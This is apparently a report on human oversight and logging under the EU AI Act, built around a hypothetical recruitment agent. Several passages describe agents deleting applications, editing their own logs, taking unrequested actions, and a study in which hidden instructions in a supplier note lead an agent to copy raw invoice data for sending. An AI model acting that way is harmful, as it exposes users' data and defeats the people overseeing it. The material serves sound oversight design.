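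Some actions happen too fast for a person to intervene. The draft covers these under "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention". A provider can slow the action down until people can keep up, have software enforce a fixed limit, or leave the action to people. For the recruitment agent, a fixed limit could block any attempt to delete an application. Deletion takes a fraction of a second, so an alert to the manager would only help explain what happened.

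Gardhouse and Oueslati criticised Article 14 because agents may act faster than people can follow. The heading suggests that the standards committee has recognised this problem. It does not show whether a provider may still sell a system when people cannot intervene in real time, or what the provider would have to do instead.

### Measures left to the retail chain

Article 14 allows the provider to leave some oversight measures to the deployer. CEN-CENELEC's draft has headings on the conditions and documentation for doing this, limitations on residual risk, and notifications. Residual risk is the risk that remains after the provider has taken its own measures. The headings suggest that there is a limit to the risk a provider can leave to the deployer, but they do not show where it is.

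AESIA has the deployer choose the system's level of autonomy and the provider build the technical mechanisms for that level, whereas Article 14 of the Act requires the provider to identify the oversight measures before sale. The two approaches are compatible if the software company offers a limited range of settings. The chain could choose whether recruiters approve every rejection or only those of applicants who meet the formal requirements, but could not switch the queue off.

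Notifications need particular care because the software company's program detects the problem, but the chain decides who is alerted. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), an international technical specification, describes how a person takes control of a system, a process that can include a confirmation. In the chain's protocol, the manager on duty could have 15 minutes to confirm that she has taken over, after which the alert would go to her deputy. Without this step, the software company would know that it had sent the alert but not whether anyone was dealing with it.

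VDE also expected the standard to cover competency requirements for overseers, which the provider would put in the instructions for use so that the chain knows whom to assign. The software company might ask for recruiters with at least six months' experience hiring shop staff, since someone new to the job may not notice when the agent ranks a good application too low.

### Understanding the output and testing for automation bias

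A recruiter who sees only a score of 34 out of 100 has little to review. The draft has headings on tools for interpreting outputs and on training material for the people assigned to oversight. AESIA recommends explanations in language suited to each reader, including what would have changed the result. For the woman from the family shop, the agent could state that it found no retail experience and that one year would have put her on the shortlist. The recruiter could then open the application, find her five years of experience and correct the mistake.

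The draft seems to go further than the Act on automation bias. Article 14 requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of the bias, while the CEN-CENELEC draft has separate headings for awareness and testing. Each of these sections starts on the same page as the one after it, so the draft probably doesn't set out a detailed test method.

AESIA describes one possible test that it calls "forced error". The provider builds a mode that makes the system produce some wrong outputs. The deployer uses this mode before introducing the system and in training, and analyses how people respond. In the insulin pump example, the system proposes an unsuitable dose, and the doctor has to notice the error, mark it and enter the correct dose.

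For the recruitment agent, the software company could supply 100 test applications, including ten wrong rejections. The chain would record how many of the ten each recruiter found and how long the review took. If recruiters found nine at three minutes per case but only four at one minute, the chain would have a good reason to limit their daily caseload. AESIA does not set a pass mark, so the companies would have to choose one and explain it.

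AESIA wants providers to restrict forced errors to test environments because they could cause real errors in live use. This precaution is reasonable for insulin, but it makes a test of recruiters less realistic, since they may be more careful than usual when they know they are being tested. Putting fictitious applicants in the live queue would better show how recruiters normally work. No real person would lose a job, but the chain would depart from AESIA's advice and would have to make sure the test cases did not affect real rankings.

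### Disregard, override, reverse and stop

The draft has separate headings for four functions that let people intervene. In the ordinary sense of the words, they would work as follows for the recruitment agent:

- **Disregard:** The recruiter ignores the ranking and reads the applications in the order in which they arrived.
- **Override:** The recruiter replaces the agent's decision with her own, for example by moving a candidate to the shortlist.
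- **Reverse:** The recruiter undoes a decision that has already taken effect, for example by reopening a rejected application.
- **Move to a safe state:** The manager stops the agent without causing new harm.

Treating them separately is useful because a product can do well on one and poorly on another. The agent may let recruiters override any ranking but have no way to reopen an application after a rejection. Even if it could reopen the application, the reversal may come too late if the applicant has taken another job.

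ISO/IEC defines a safe state as one that does not have or lead to unwanted consequences or loss of control, and counts uncertain states as unsafe. Suppose the manager stops the agent just after it has passed 40 rejections to the email system. If nobody can tell which rejections went out, the agent is not yet in a safe state, even though it has stopped. The stop function therefore has to halt the email system too and show which messages it has sent.

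AESIA also calls for a way to deactivate the system immediately, whatever its level of autonomy, and mentions a business continuity plan for restoring the process. For the chain, this means having recruiters who can read applications without the system. AESIA wants the system to record the action it proposed or carried out and the action the responsible person finally took.

### A protocol for the recruitment agent

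The table below gives an example for a chain that receives about 3,000 applications a week. The figures are assumptions, and neither the draft's headings nor AESIA's guideline prescribes them.

| What the agent does | Reaction time | Measure | Responsible person | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks the candidates for a vacancy | Before the chain sends interview invitations | Retrospective review of 20 randomly chosen low-ranked applications | Recruiter for the vacancy | If the recruiter would have interviewed two or more of the 20, she ranks the candidates by hand |
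| Proposes a rejection | One working day | The email waits in a queue until a recruiter has decided | Recruiter on duty | The agent stops proposing rejections when 400 are waiting |
| Rejects less than 50% or more than 70% of a day's applicants | Two hours during working time | An alert to the manager, while all outgoing emails pause automatically | HR manager on duty, then her deputy | The emails stay paused until the manager has found the cause |
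| Tries to delete an application or change the job criteria | Too short for a person | Access rights block the action, and the manager receives an alert | Software company for the block, HR manager for the follow-up | The agent stops after the first attempt until the software company has investigated |
| Adds to its notes on past hiring | One week | A weekly rerun of 200 fixed test applications | Product manager at the software company | If a ranking moves beyond the agreed limit, the agent pauses |
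| Works with a new language model for the first day | 15 minutes | Continuous monitoring of rankings and proposed rejections | Senior recruiter, with the software company on call | The recruiter stops the agent if she sees a type of error that did not occur in testing |

For a single vacancy, the first stopping rule catches a badly faulty agent but will usually miss a moderately faulty one, even if the recruiter recognises every mistake. If one in five low-ranked applicants deserved an interview, a random sample of 20 from a large pool would contain at least two of them 93% of the time. If one in twenty did, this would happen only 26% of the time. The HR manager can improve on this by adding up the results across vacancies. Over ten vacancies, the recruiters would check 200 applications and, at one mistake in twenty, would find about ten mistakes.

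The 50% to 70% range cannot show whom the agent rejects, which is a different weakness. The protocol would also need to compare rejection rates by age, provided the chain may lawfully use the data for this.

The software company would put the measures meant for the chain in its instructions for use and the reasons for choosing them in its technical documentation. CEN-CENELEC's draft has a heading for each of these documents. For deployers, AESIA lists one document that explains the chosen level of autonomy and another that sets out the procedure for it. The chain could base both on a copy of the table, but it would have to add why it considers one working day and four recruiters enough.

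### What the procedure leaves to judgement

The draft gives providers a common list of questions about risk scenarios, reaction times, overload, automation bias and the four ways to intervene. An authority can look for these topics in each provider's documents, and will find it harder to accept a file that contains only the statement that "a human reviews all decisions".

CEN-CENELEC's draft standard on risk management requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The headings of the oversight draft also give no alarm thresholds or staffing numbers, and a standard for every sector could hardly set figures that suit them all. So the software company will probably have to decide for itself how many wrongful rejections are acceptable and how many cases a recruiter can review in a day.

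There are good reasons for the standard not to set fixed numbers. A reaction time of one working day may be suitable for a rejection email but could be fatal for a patient using an insulin pump. Article 14 requires measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Fixed numbers can also become targets. If the standard required recruiters to open 20 applications per vacancy, some would open exactly 20 without reading them, and a provider with a better method would have little reason to use it.

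The objection is that buyers and authorities will struggle to compare products. Suppose one software company accepts one wrongful rejection in every 1,000 rejections and its competitor accepts one in 50. Both have documented their criteria and followed every step. At 1,800 rejections a week over 50 weeks, the first company's agent could wrongly reject 90 people a year and the second's 1,800. A retail chain that saw only the two declarations of conformity would not know the difference. The problem is worse because recruitment software needs no outside assessment, so the company that benefits from a lenient threshold also sets it.

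The objection is strong, but answering it does not require a single threshold for everyone. The standard could leave the acceptable level open and still require all providers to report the same few figures, such as the share of planted errors that trained reviewers catch and the time they take per case. The retail chain can ask for these figures now, as a condition of buying the agent.

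## What logs must record and what they can prove

The retail chain can report how long its recruiters spend on each case only if the software records when they open an application and when they decide. The AI Act calls such automatic records of events "logs". An authority will probably ask for them after a complaint, because they can show what the agent and the recruiters did on a particular day, while a procedure describes only what should happen.

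### The duties in Articles 12, 19 and 26(6)

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. The software company must build this function so that it records events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let the deployer monitor the system in use. A recruiter's notes may be useful, but they don't meet this requirement because the system does not generate them.

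The Act specifies log entries only for remote biometric identification. Those systems must record the start and end of each use, the database they searched, the input data that led to a match and the people who verified it. For recruitment, the software company has to work out what to record based on the purposes in Article 12.

Taken literally, Article 12 would allow a product that lets the customer turn off logging. The software company should leave out that option, because a chain that turned logging off to save storage could later prove very little.

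Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs, and Article 26(6) requires deployers to do the same. Sharma's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* summarises the deployer's duty as covering logs under the deployer's control. The retention period must suit the system's purpose and last at least six months, unless EU or national law provides otherwise.

Keeping logs for six months may not be enough for recruitment. If the chain compares rejection rates by age once a year, in December, its logs will go back only to June, and it cannot examine the rejections from spring.

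### How the draft standard selects events

CEN-CENELEC's draft logging standard, prEN 18229-1, defines an event as any change of state or circumstances over time. Its examples include changes in input data, performance, use of computing power, security status and data quality. An expected change that does not occur also counts. If a recruiter should have decided on a rejection within one working day and has not, the missing decision is an event. Software that records only clicks would miss it, so someone has to program the deadline into it.

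Under this definition, almost everything the agent does is an event, so the provider has to choose which events to log. The provider starts from the hazardous situations in its risk analysis, which are circumstances that expose people to a possible source of harm. In the earlier scenario, the language model undervalues informal work experience. To investigate this later, the software company would need the score, the experience the agent found in the application, and the recruiter's decision.

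The draft has separate headings for events that may indicate a substantial modification, events for monitoring after sale, and events that help the deployer. A new language model or a change to the agent's notes on past hiring would go under the first heading. Another heading calls for continually reassessing what to log.

### Traceability and the kind of harm

CEN-CENELEC defines traceability for Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning" from automatic logs. The account is sufficient if an authority or the provider can verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose.

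After a complaint, the logs would have to show that the assessed version of the agent was running and that it was used for its intended purpose, ranking applicants for a shop job. The definition does not require them to show that the ranking was right. A company that expects to defend individual decisions, for example in a discrimination case, should record more.

The provider must also choose a level of traceability that suits the system's purpose, by asking questions about each hazardous situation, starting with whether the harm is irreversible. If it is, the provider must keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it.

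A wrongful rejection is arguably irreversible once the chain has filled the job. Suppose the chain compares rejection rates once a year to look for discrimination and then needs three months to investigate. It would have to keep its oldest log entries for 15 months. A company that looks for harm more often can delete its logs sooner. If the chain compared rates monthly, four months would be enough for this purpose, and the legal minimum of six months would apply instead.

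### What ISO/IEC 24970 adds

The European draft builds on ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international standard contains the technical foundations, while the European one connects them to the AI Act and can create a presumption of conformity. In June 2026, the international standard was at the final draft stage.

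In the 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970, which CEN-CENELEC also put to enquiry, a log entry can contain a time, a source, a code for the type of event, the data itself and a severity level. Normal operation, automated monitoring and human oversight can all trigger entries. For the recruitment agent, normal operation would trigger an entry for a proposed rejection, monitoring would trigger one for an unusual rejection rate, and oversight would trigger one for a recruiter's correction.

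VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of both drafts, lists what a log should record about errors, including the failed operation, retries, fallback measures and escalation. For example, if the agent resends a rejection email because the email system didn't confirm the first one, the log should show both attempts so that someone can later explain why the applicant received two.

Under the ISO/IEC draft, the technical documentation must justify the criteria for choosing which events to log and the accuracy of the timestamps. Timestamp accuracy can determine what a log proves. If the email system's clock is three minutes slow, the log may show that a rejection went out before the recruiter approved it, even though she approved it first.

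### A log entry for one rejection

The example below continues the case of the woman who worked in her parents' shop for five years. The agent proposes to reject her, and a recruiter reviews the proposal. The values are invented.

| Field | Sample value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Time of proposal | 14 March 2028, 09:12:31 | When did the agent act? |
| Version | Agent 3.2, language model of 1 February, instructions 14, hiring notes 88 | Was this the system that the software company assessed? |
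| Input reference | Application 20418, with a digital fingerprint of the file | What did the agent read, and has anyone changed it since? |
| Tool call | Read the applicant database, then placed the standard letter in the queue | What did the agent do, and was it allowed to? |
| Output | Score 34, rejection proposed, "no retail experience found" | What result did the agent produce? |
| Alert | None, with 61% of the day's applicants rejected so far | Did an automatic check find anything unusual? |
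| Reviewer | Recruiter R-07 | Who was responsible for the review? |
| Decision | Rejection confirmed, no comment | Did the reviewer accept or change the result? |
| Time of review | Opened at 10:42:05, confirmed at 10:42:17 | Did the review happen before the email went out, and how long did it take? |

*ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao et al., 2026) treats a system ID, timestamp, input reference, output, operator ID and risk flags as mandatory. Article 12 does not list these fields for recruitment, but they are a sensible minimum, and the sample entry includes them all.

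The version field needs more than the product's version number. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes an advisory chatbot that did not log each request's "temperature", a setting that controls how much chance affects a language model's output. Two identical questions could receive contradictory advice, and nobody could tell why from the records. For the recruitment agent, the field also needs a version number for the hiring notes, because changes in them can cause drift.

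The reason in the output field is text the model wrote, and it may not be the real cause of the score. To find that cause, the software company may also need records from development. *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to Article 12, recommends tracking experiments and data versions so that developers can trace a result back to the training data.

### How logs become compliance evidence

At 3,000 applications a week, six months of logs cover 78,000 applications, far more than an inspector could read. The companies can have a program check the logs instead.

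Someone first writes a requirement as a rule that a program can test, such as "every rejection email must follow a decision by an authorised recruiter". Every night, the program compares the email system's records with the recruiters' decisions. On a day with 340 rejection emails, it might find 338 matching decisions. It saves the rule, the time, the result and links to the other two emails. The HR manager can investigate these the next morning, and an authority can repeat the comparison a year later if the logs still exist.

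A result like this is much better evidence than a yearly statement that recruiters approve all rejections, but it depends on the rule the program applies. If the list of authorised recruiters still includes someone who left the company in January, the program will accept decisions made from that person's account.

### What researchers have built and tested

*Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) adapts OSCAL, a cybersecurity format that NIST developed so that organisations can write security requirements and test results in a form software can read. The researchers added 16 properties for AI, including the threshold for a test, the reason for choosing it and the risk it addresses. Their software runs the tests while a developer trains a model. It also records digital fingerprints of the data and a list of the software components.

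The researchers tried it on a credit scoring model with 1,000 loan records and five checks. Three checks examined the training data before training. One of these compared how often different age groups received a favourable outcome. The ratio was 0.286, below the minimum of 0.50, so the software recorded a failure and opened a task to correct it. The other four checks passed. The researchers then reweighted the data to reduce differences between men and women, which left the age problem in place.

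The result for gender shows why an auditor should recalculate some of the figures. The paper reports a ratio of 0.818, just above the minimum of 0.80. It also reports favourable outcomes for 35.16% of women and 27.68% of men, which gives a failing ratio of 0.787. The paper does not explain the difference. The output files matched the official format, but this does not show that the figures are correct.

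In a second test, the same software checked a model that marks anatomical structures in CT scans and produced 37 results, split by patients' age and gender. Both tests produced evidence from before a product is sold. The software company could use this approach to document how it tested its agent, but not to prove what the agent did on 14 March. The researchers propose a similar program for systems in use but have not yet built it. The lead author founded the company that develops the testing software.

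Paul and Nandy wrote 43 checks that run before release, at release and during use. Seven of the checks concern logs, including whether they are complete, whether the company keeps them long enough, and whether someone could alter them unnoticed. The researchers compared the checks with manual audits of two systems, the advisory chatbot and a marketing text generator.

The checks found all eight problems that the manual audit had found in the chatbot and all four in the text generator. For the chatbot, the work took 18 hours instead of 72, and people spent 14 of the 18 hours reviewing the failures. One check detected that the company had rebuilt the chatbot's document collection. After three rebuilds in six weeks, the share of answers with invented content had risen from 3.2% to 7.1%, although the model had not changed.

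Paul and Nandy also address the lack of numbers in the Act. For robustness, they calculate the minimum pass rate like this:

minimum pass rate = the higher of (industry floor) and (provider's documented rate − tolerated loss)

Suppose the software company states in its documentation that the agent resists 95% of attempts to manipulate it through hidden text in a CV. If the company tolerates a loss of three percentage points and the industry floor is 90%, the agent must resist at least 92%. The program stores all three inputs with the result, so an authority can object to the tolerated loss itself. That would be difficult if a developer had written "92%" into the code without explanation.

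These results are promising, but they come from only two systems. Matching a manual audit does not show that the audit found everything. The 18 hours are audit labour, so a company starting from nothing should expect to spend additional time writing and adapting the checks.

Driouich and colleagues, who work at the travel technology company Amadeus, built a tool that reads companies' answers to compliance questionnaires and identifies what is missing. It distinguishes 20 types of gap, five of them in logging:

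- The log leaves out required events.
- Entries lack required fields.
- The company keeps logs for less than six months.
- People record events by hand or only for a sample.
- The log does not identify the version of the system.

The researchers tested the tool on 41 answers about nine AI systems, in which two experts had found 37 gaps. Its F1 score, which falls with both missed gaps and wrong reports, was 0.831 out of 1. A general language model given the same gap descriptions and a few examples scored 0.533. Judging by its detailed scores, the tool found 32 of the 37 gaps and made eight wrong reports, so a compliance officer would still have to check its output.

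The evidence on logging is limited because only two of the nine systems had a logging gap. The tool correctly identified retention periods that were too short, but only by comparing the period a company states with the legal minimum. If the chain writes "twelve months" in the questionnaire but its software deletes entries after 30 days, the tool will find no problem, whereas a check of the logs would reveal the early deletion.

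### Recorded reviews may still be careless

Logs can disprove a careful review more easily than they can prove one. In the sample entry, recruiter R-07 confirmed the rejection twelve seconds after opening the application, which is almost certainly too little time to read five years of work history. If the log had shown four minutes, she might have read every line, or she might have been doing something else.

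Recording which documents recruiters opened and the reasons they gave, which helps under the GDPR, would make the log more informative here too. One of Paul and Nandy's checks compares the number of waiting cases with the reviewers' capacity, so it would flag the rush of applications before Christmas regardless of what each recruiter clicks. If the chain tests its recruiters with planted errors, the log should mark these cases so that nobody later mistakes them for real applications.

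### Events that the system never recorded

A recruiter might export the agent's ranking to a spreadsheet, delete everyone below tenth place and phone the rest. The agent's log would look normal because nobody programmed the agent to record what happens in the spreadsheet. The ISO/IEC draft that CEN-CENELEC put to enquiry acknowledges that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running.

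The remedy in both logging drafts is to keep revising which events are logged. Nannini and colleagues recommend, for legal reasons, an inventory of everything the agent can read, write and send. This inventory would also show where the log has gaps. The chain can then compare the log with records from other systems. If the telephone system shows calls to ten applicants but the agent's log shows no recruiter opening their files, someone is working outside the system.

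Logging can also fail. The ISO/IEC draft requires the technical documentation to specify what happens when, for example, the log's memory is full. For the recruitment agent, the safest response would be to stop proposing rejections until logging works again.

An agent that can write to its own log could also change it, so the log belongs on a system that the agent cannot edit. A common protection is to give each entry a digital fingerprint calculated from its content and the previous entry's fingerprint. Anyone who alters the entry of 14 March would then have to recalculate every later fingerprint. The software company could still do this if it controlled the whole log, but sending the latest fingerprint to the retail chain every evening would rule that out.

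### Logs that other companies hold

The chain may have only a small part of the record. If the software company runs the agent on its own servers, it holds the scores and versions. The supplier of the language model may hold the requests to the model, and the email supplier has a record of which messages arrived. Since Article 26(6) covers only logs under the deployer's control, the chain could comply with it and still be unable to reconstruct any rejection.

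The software company can solve this in the written agreements with suppliers that the Act requires, and the chain needs similar terms in its own contract. The contracts should specify who keeps which logs, for how long, and how quickly they must hand them over. All the companies should also use the same ID for each application, because otherwise nobody can match the email supplier's record with the agent's. According to VDE, the drafts allow third parties to access logs only if they have permission, store the logs securely and delete them when they no longer need them.

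A company cannot use a contract to recover records that nobody made. In Paul and Nandy's chatbot case, the company had fine-tuned its model on 42,000 question-and-answer pairs. A third of these came from a contractor with no documented quality process, and the company could not say who had written them.

Many deployers also lack records that they could easily create themselves. Sharma, a consultant, has assessed about a dozen organisations and keeps finding gaps in five places:

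- **Inventory:** Staff name three or four AI systems, and then the HR team mentions a screening tool that it is trying out.
- **Classification:** Teams have opinions on whether a system is high-risk, but no approved note that explains why.
- **Oversight:** The organisation has a chart of departments but has not recorded who reviews the system, what they may decide and when they must intervene.
- **Monitoring and logs:** A general retention policy exists, but nobody can show that it covers the AI system or knows how to retrieve the logs.
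- **Incidents:** Staff do not know when to suspend the system or whom to inform.

His sample is small and consists of organisations that wanted help, so it cannot show how common these gaps are. His advice is still sound. He recommends starting with the inventory, because the other records depend on it, and ending with a test of whether monitoring, log retention and escalation work. The chain could pick one rejection from five months ago and time how long it takes to assemble the complete entry. If the software company needs three weeks to find its part, the chain should know that before an authority asks for the entry.

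### Long retention and data protection

The GDPR bars organisations from keeping personal data longer than its purpose requires. The agent's logs contain data on thousands of rejected applicants and record how fast each recruiter works. Other EU law takes precedence over the AI Act's retention rule in Article 26(6), so the chain cannot cite that rule to justify keeping everything for years.

The companies can avoid much of the conflict by setting a separate retention period for each field. The log can refer to an application by number and leave the CV in the applicant database, which has its own deletion date. The companies can keep the version, the score and the reviewer's decision longer than the applicant's name. But once the chain has deleted the CV, nobody can check whether the agent overlooked five years of experience, so the chain should keep the CV for at least as long as an applicant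 can challenge the rejection.

The ISO/IEC draft also mentions de-identification, which means altering data so that nobody can identify the person. This can remove information the chain needs to detect discrimination. For example, a log without ages cannot show that the agent rejects older applicants. If it may lawfully use age data, the chain could keep an age group instead of a date of birth and compare rejection rates across groups every month. It could then store the monthly results for years and delete the individual entries much earlier.

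Restricting access reduces the risk to data that must be kept. Swiss rules reproduced by EDOEB, the country's data protection authority, require organisations to keep logs of personal data use for at least one year, separately from the system that processes the data. Only people who check data protection or maintain the data's security may see the logs, and only for that purpose. The rules do not apply to the retail chain in the EU, but it could adopt the same separation. The HR manager would see the logs when she investigates an alert, but a shop manager could not use them to find out which recruiter is slowest.

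## How well human reviewers catch errors

A log can show that a recruiter confirmed a rejection after twelve seconds, but not how many mistakes she would have caught with more time. Researchers measure how well people catch errors by giving them cases with known errors and counting how many they notice. In two experiments from 2026, people supervising an AI agent let through 24% to 60% of the actions they should have stopped, depending on how the software involved them.

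### Oversight as a detection task

A recruiter who reviews proposed rejections can go wrong by missing a wrong rejection or by objecting to a correct one. Two rates describe how often each happens:

- **Detection rate (H):** the share of wrong rejections that she flags.
- **False alarm rate (F):** the share of correct rejections that she flags by mistake.

Neither rate means much alone. A recruiter who objects to every rejection has a detection rate of 100%, but she can't tell good decisions from bad ones. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology, therefore combines the two rates into a measure of sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d prime":

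d' = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If d' is zero, the reviewer cannot distinguish errors from correct decisions. If the recruiter flags 60% of the wrong rejections and 5% of the correct ones, z(H) is 0.25, z(F) is −1.64, and d' is about 1.9.

The theory also describes how much evidence a reviewer needs before she objects, which it calls the criterion. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) studies language models that check other systems' recommendations, but its distinction between sensitivity and the criterion also fits people. Sensitivity is how different flawed and sound work look to the reviewer, and the criterion is where she draws the line between them.

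Telling recruiters to be stricter shifts their decision threshold. The table shows the results for a recruiter with a d' of 1.9 if the agent proposes 1,800 rejections a week, 90 of them wrong.

| Recruiter's approach | False alarm rate | Detection rate | Wrong rejections caught | Correct rejections flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 1% | 33% | 30 | 17 |
| As in the example | 5% | 60% | 54 | 86 |
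| Strict | 20% | 85% | 77 | 342 |

The strict recruiter catches 23 more mistakes than the recruiter in the example, but also questions 256 more correct decisions. The retail chain may consider this worthwhile, because a second look takes a few minutes, while a wrongful rejection can deny someone a job. But the instruction has not made her better at recognising mistakes. A clearer display would do that if it raised her detection rate to 80% with false alarms still at 5%. Her d' would then rise to 2.5, and she would catch 72 mistakes.

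Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is a misleading measure of how well reviewers catch errors. The recruiter in the example decides correctly in 93% of cases, while someone who approves every rejection unread scores 95%. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) similarly criticises evaluations of AI-assisted decisions because accuracy figures do not show whether a design has changed how much evidence people require.

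Differing definitions can also make studies hard to compare. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), for example, defines a hit as a person accepting correct advice, not catching an error.

### Why reviewers miss rare errors

Reviewers tend to catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, and this can happen even if they are careful. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) explains that the best criterion depends on how common errors are and on the costs and benefits of each outcome. In a simple version, a reviewer should object when the evidence fits a wrong decision at least β times as well as a correct one:

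β = (correct decisions ÷ wrong decisions) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

Suppose the chain considers a missed mistake five times as bad as a false alarm. If 5% of the rejections are wrong, β is 19 ÷ 5, or 3.8, and a recruiter with a d' of 1.9 does best by catching about 60% of the mistakes. If the software company improves the agent so that only 1% are wrong, β rises to 19.8, and a recruiter with the same skill and values does best by catching only about 27%.

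The better agent still helps applicants, because missed mistakes fall from 36 to about 13 a week. But the chain can't assume that its recruiters will catch 60% of the mistakes that remain.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring. There is also some evidence from recruitment that good software makes experienced people careless, which one study calls "falling asleep at the wheel". In that study, summarised in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI system but did worse than inexperienced colleagues when they received a higher-quality one.

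### People who approve an agent's actions

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's actions. In one scenario, a user wants the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file. The agent then asks permission to send the file. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient and the file name looks harmless, so a reviewer can object only if she knows how the agent made the file.

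Each volunteer used one of four interfaces and made twelve decisions, half of them about unsafe actions. The rates and times below come from the study, and the d' values are calculated from the rates.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions denied (H) | Harmless actions denied (F) | d' | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.3 | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.4 | 23 seconds |
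| Also the user's instructions and a log in time order | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.6 | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked and summarised | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.8 | 33 seconds |

As reviewers saw more, they became slightly more suspicious but also better at telling the actions apart. False alarms rose from 8.3% to 14.2%. If only their suspicion had changed, the detection rate would have risen to about 57%, well below the observed 76%.

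The benefit of the linked summary over the plain log is uncertain. Hossain and colleagues estimate that it reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with each interface. Only 20 people used each version, and the researchers did not register their analysis in advance.

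For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) ran a preregistered study with 113 US residents who did not work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and 5.9% of the necessary ones, which gives a d' of 1.8, close to the recruiter's in the example.

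Approval rates varied widely by action. 21% of participants approved a public post saying that the user was travelling, 35% let the assistant read bank transactions, and 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport. Some participants may have wanted the call, so the overall detection rate may understate how well they understood what was happening.

Yan also tested whether people do better if they set rules beforehand. A second group could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that the assistant asked about. Overall, the share of unrequested actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than for people who reviewed each action. Yan added participants to this group after the initial random assignment, which weakens the comparison somewhat.

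Participants reported a high degree of control under every design in the study, including the one that protected them least. So a survey in which recruiters say they feel in control of the agent is poor evidence that they control it.

### Habit and time pressure at work

Experiments on human review last minutes, but a recruiter may review the same agent's decisions for years. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 11,429 reviews from seven months by 400 software developers who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each developer's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments per review fell by 22% from the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest tenth.

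The agents' code may have improved, which would justify more approvals. Yu and colleagues could not rule this out because they had no measure of the code's quality, which is also needed to calculate a detection rate. They consider habit the more likely explanation, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals, which the retail chain could easily do with its own logs.

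Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Because the sample includes only failures, it cannot show how often approval prompts prevent harm.

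Time pressure has a similar effect. In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said that how closely they watched an agent depended partly on time and fatigue. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers took about twice as long with the best interface as with the short description, so in five hours they could make around 540 decisions instead of 1,100. A company that buys the better interface but doesn't reduce reviewers' caseloads may lose much of the benefit.

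### Automation bias in hiring

Hiring decisions often have no clearly right answer, so researchers look for patterns across many choices. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people choose candidates for 16 jobs with simulated AI recommendations. The candidates were equally qualified men from four ethnic groups, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems hiring biases study finds* (2025). People working without AI or with neutral AI picked white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants followed it, and *BiasLab* (2026) reports that up to 90% chose the favoured candidates.

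A recruiter in this experiment could defend every choice because each candidate was suitable. She would have had to compare her choices across dozens of vacancies to see the discrimination. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) cites an experiment in which about 60% of participants failed to recognise a hiring algorithm's bias even when explicitly prompted to look for it.

In the largest study with professionals, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose between two applicants twelve times. Some had no AI, some had a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and some had a "generic" one that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of system they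 had and warned those with the generic one that it could lead them to discriminate.

The warning made little difference, because participants followed the discriminatory system as readily as the fair one. They had favoured women when deciding without AI, but showed no preference with the fair system and favoured men with the discriminatory one.

Yet even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, these professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following its advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. Participants often overrode the fair system to choose applicants who matched their own preferences.

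The two hiring studies differ on how strongly people follow AI, but in both, biased recommendations led to biased choices. The second also shows that a high override rate does not prove that oversight is good. If the retail chain's recruiters often correct the agent, the chain should check whether their corrections help the applicants the agent treats unfairly or mainly those who resemble the recruiters.

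### What explanations and training can achieve

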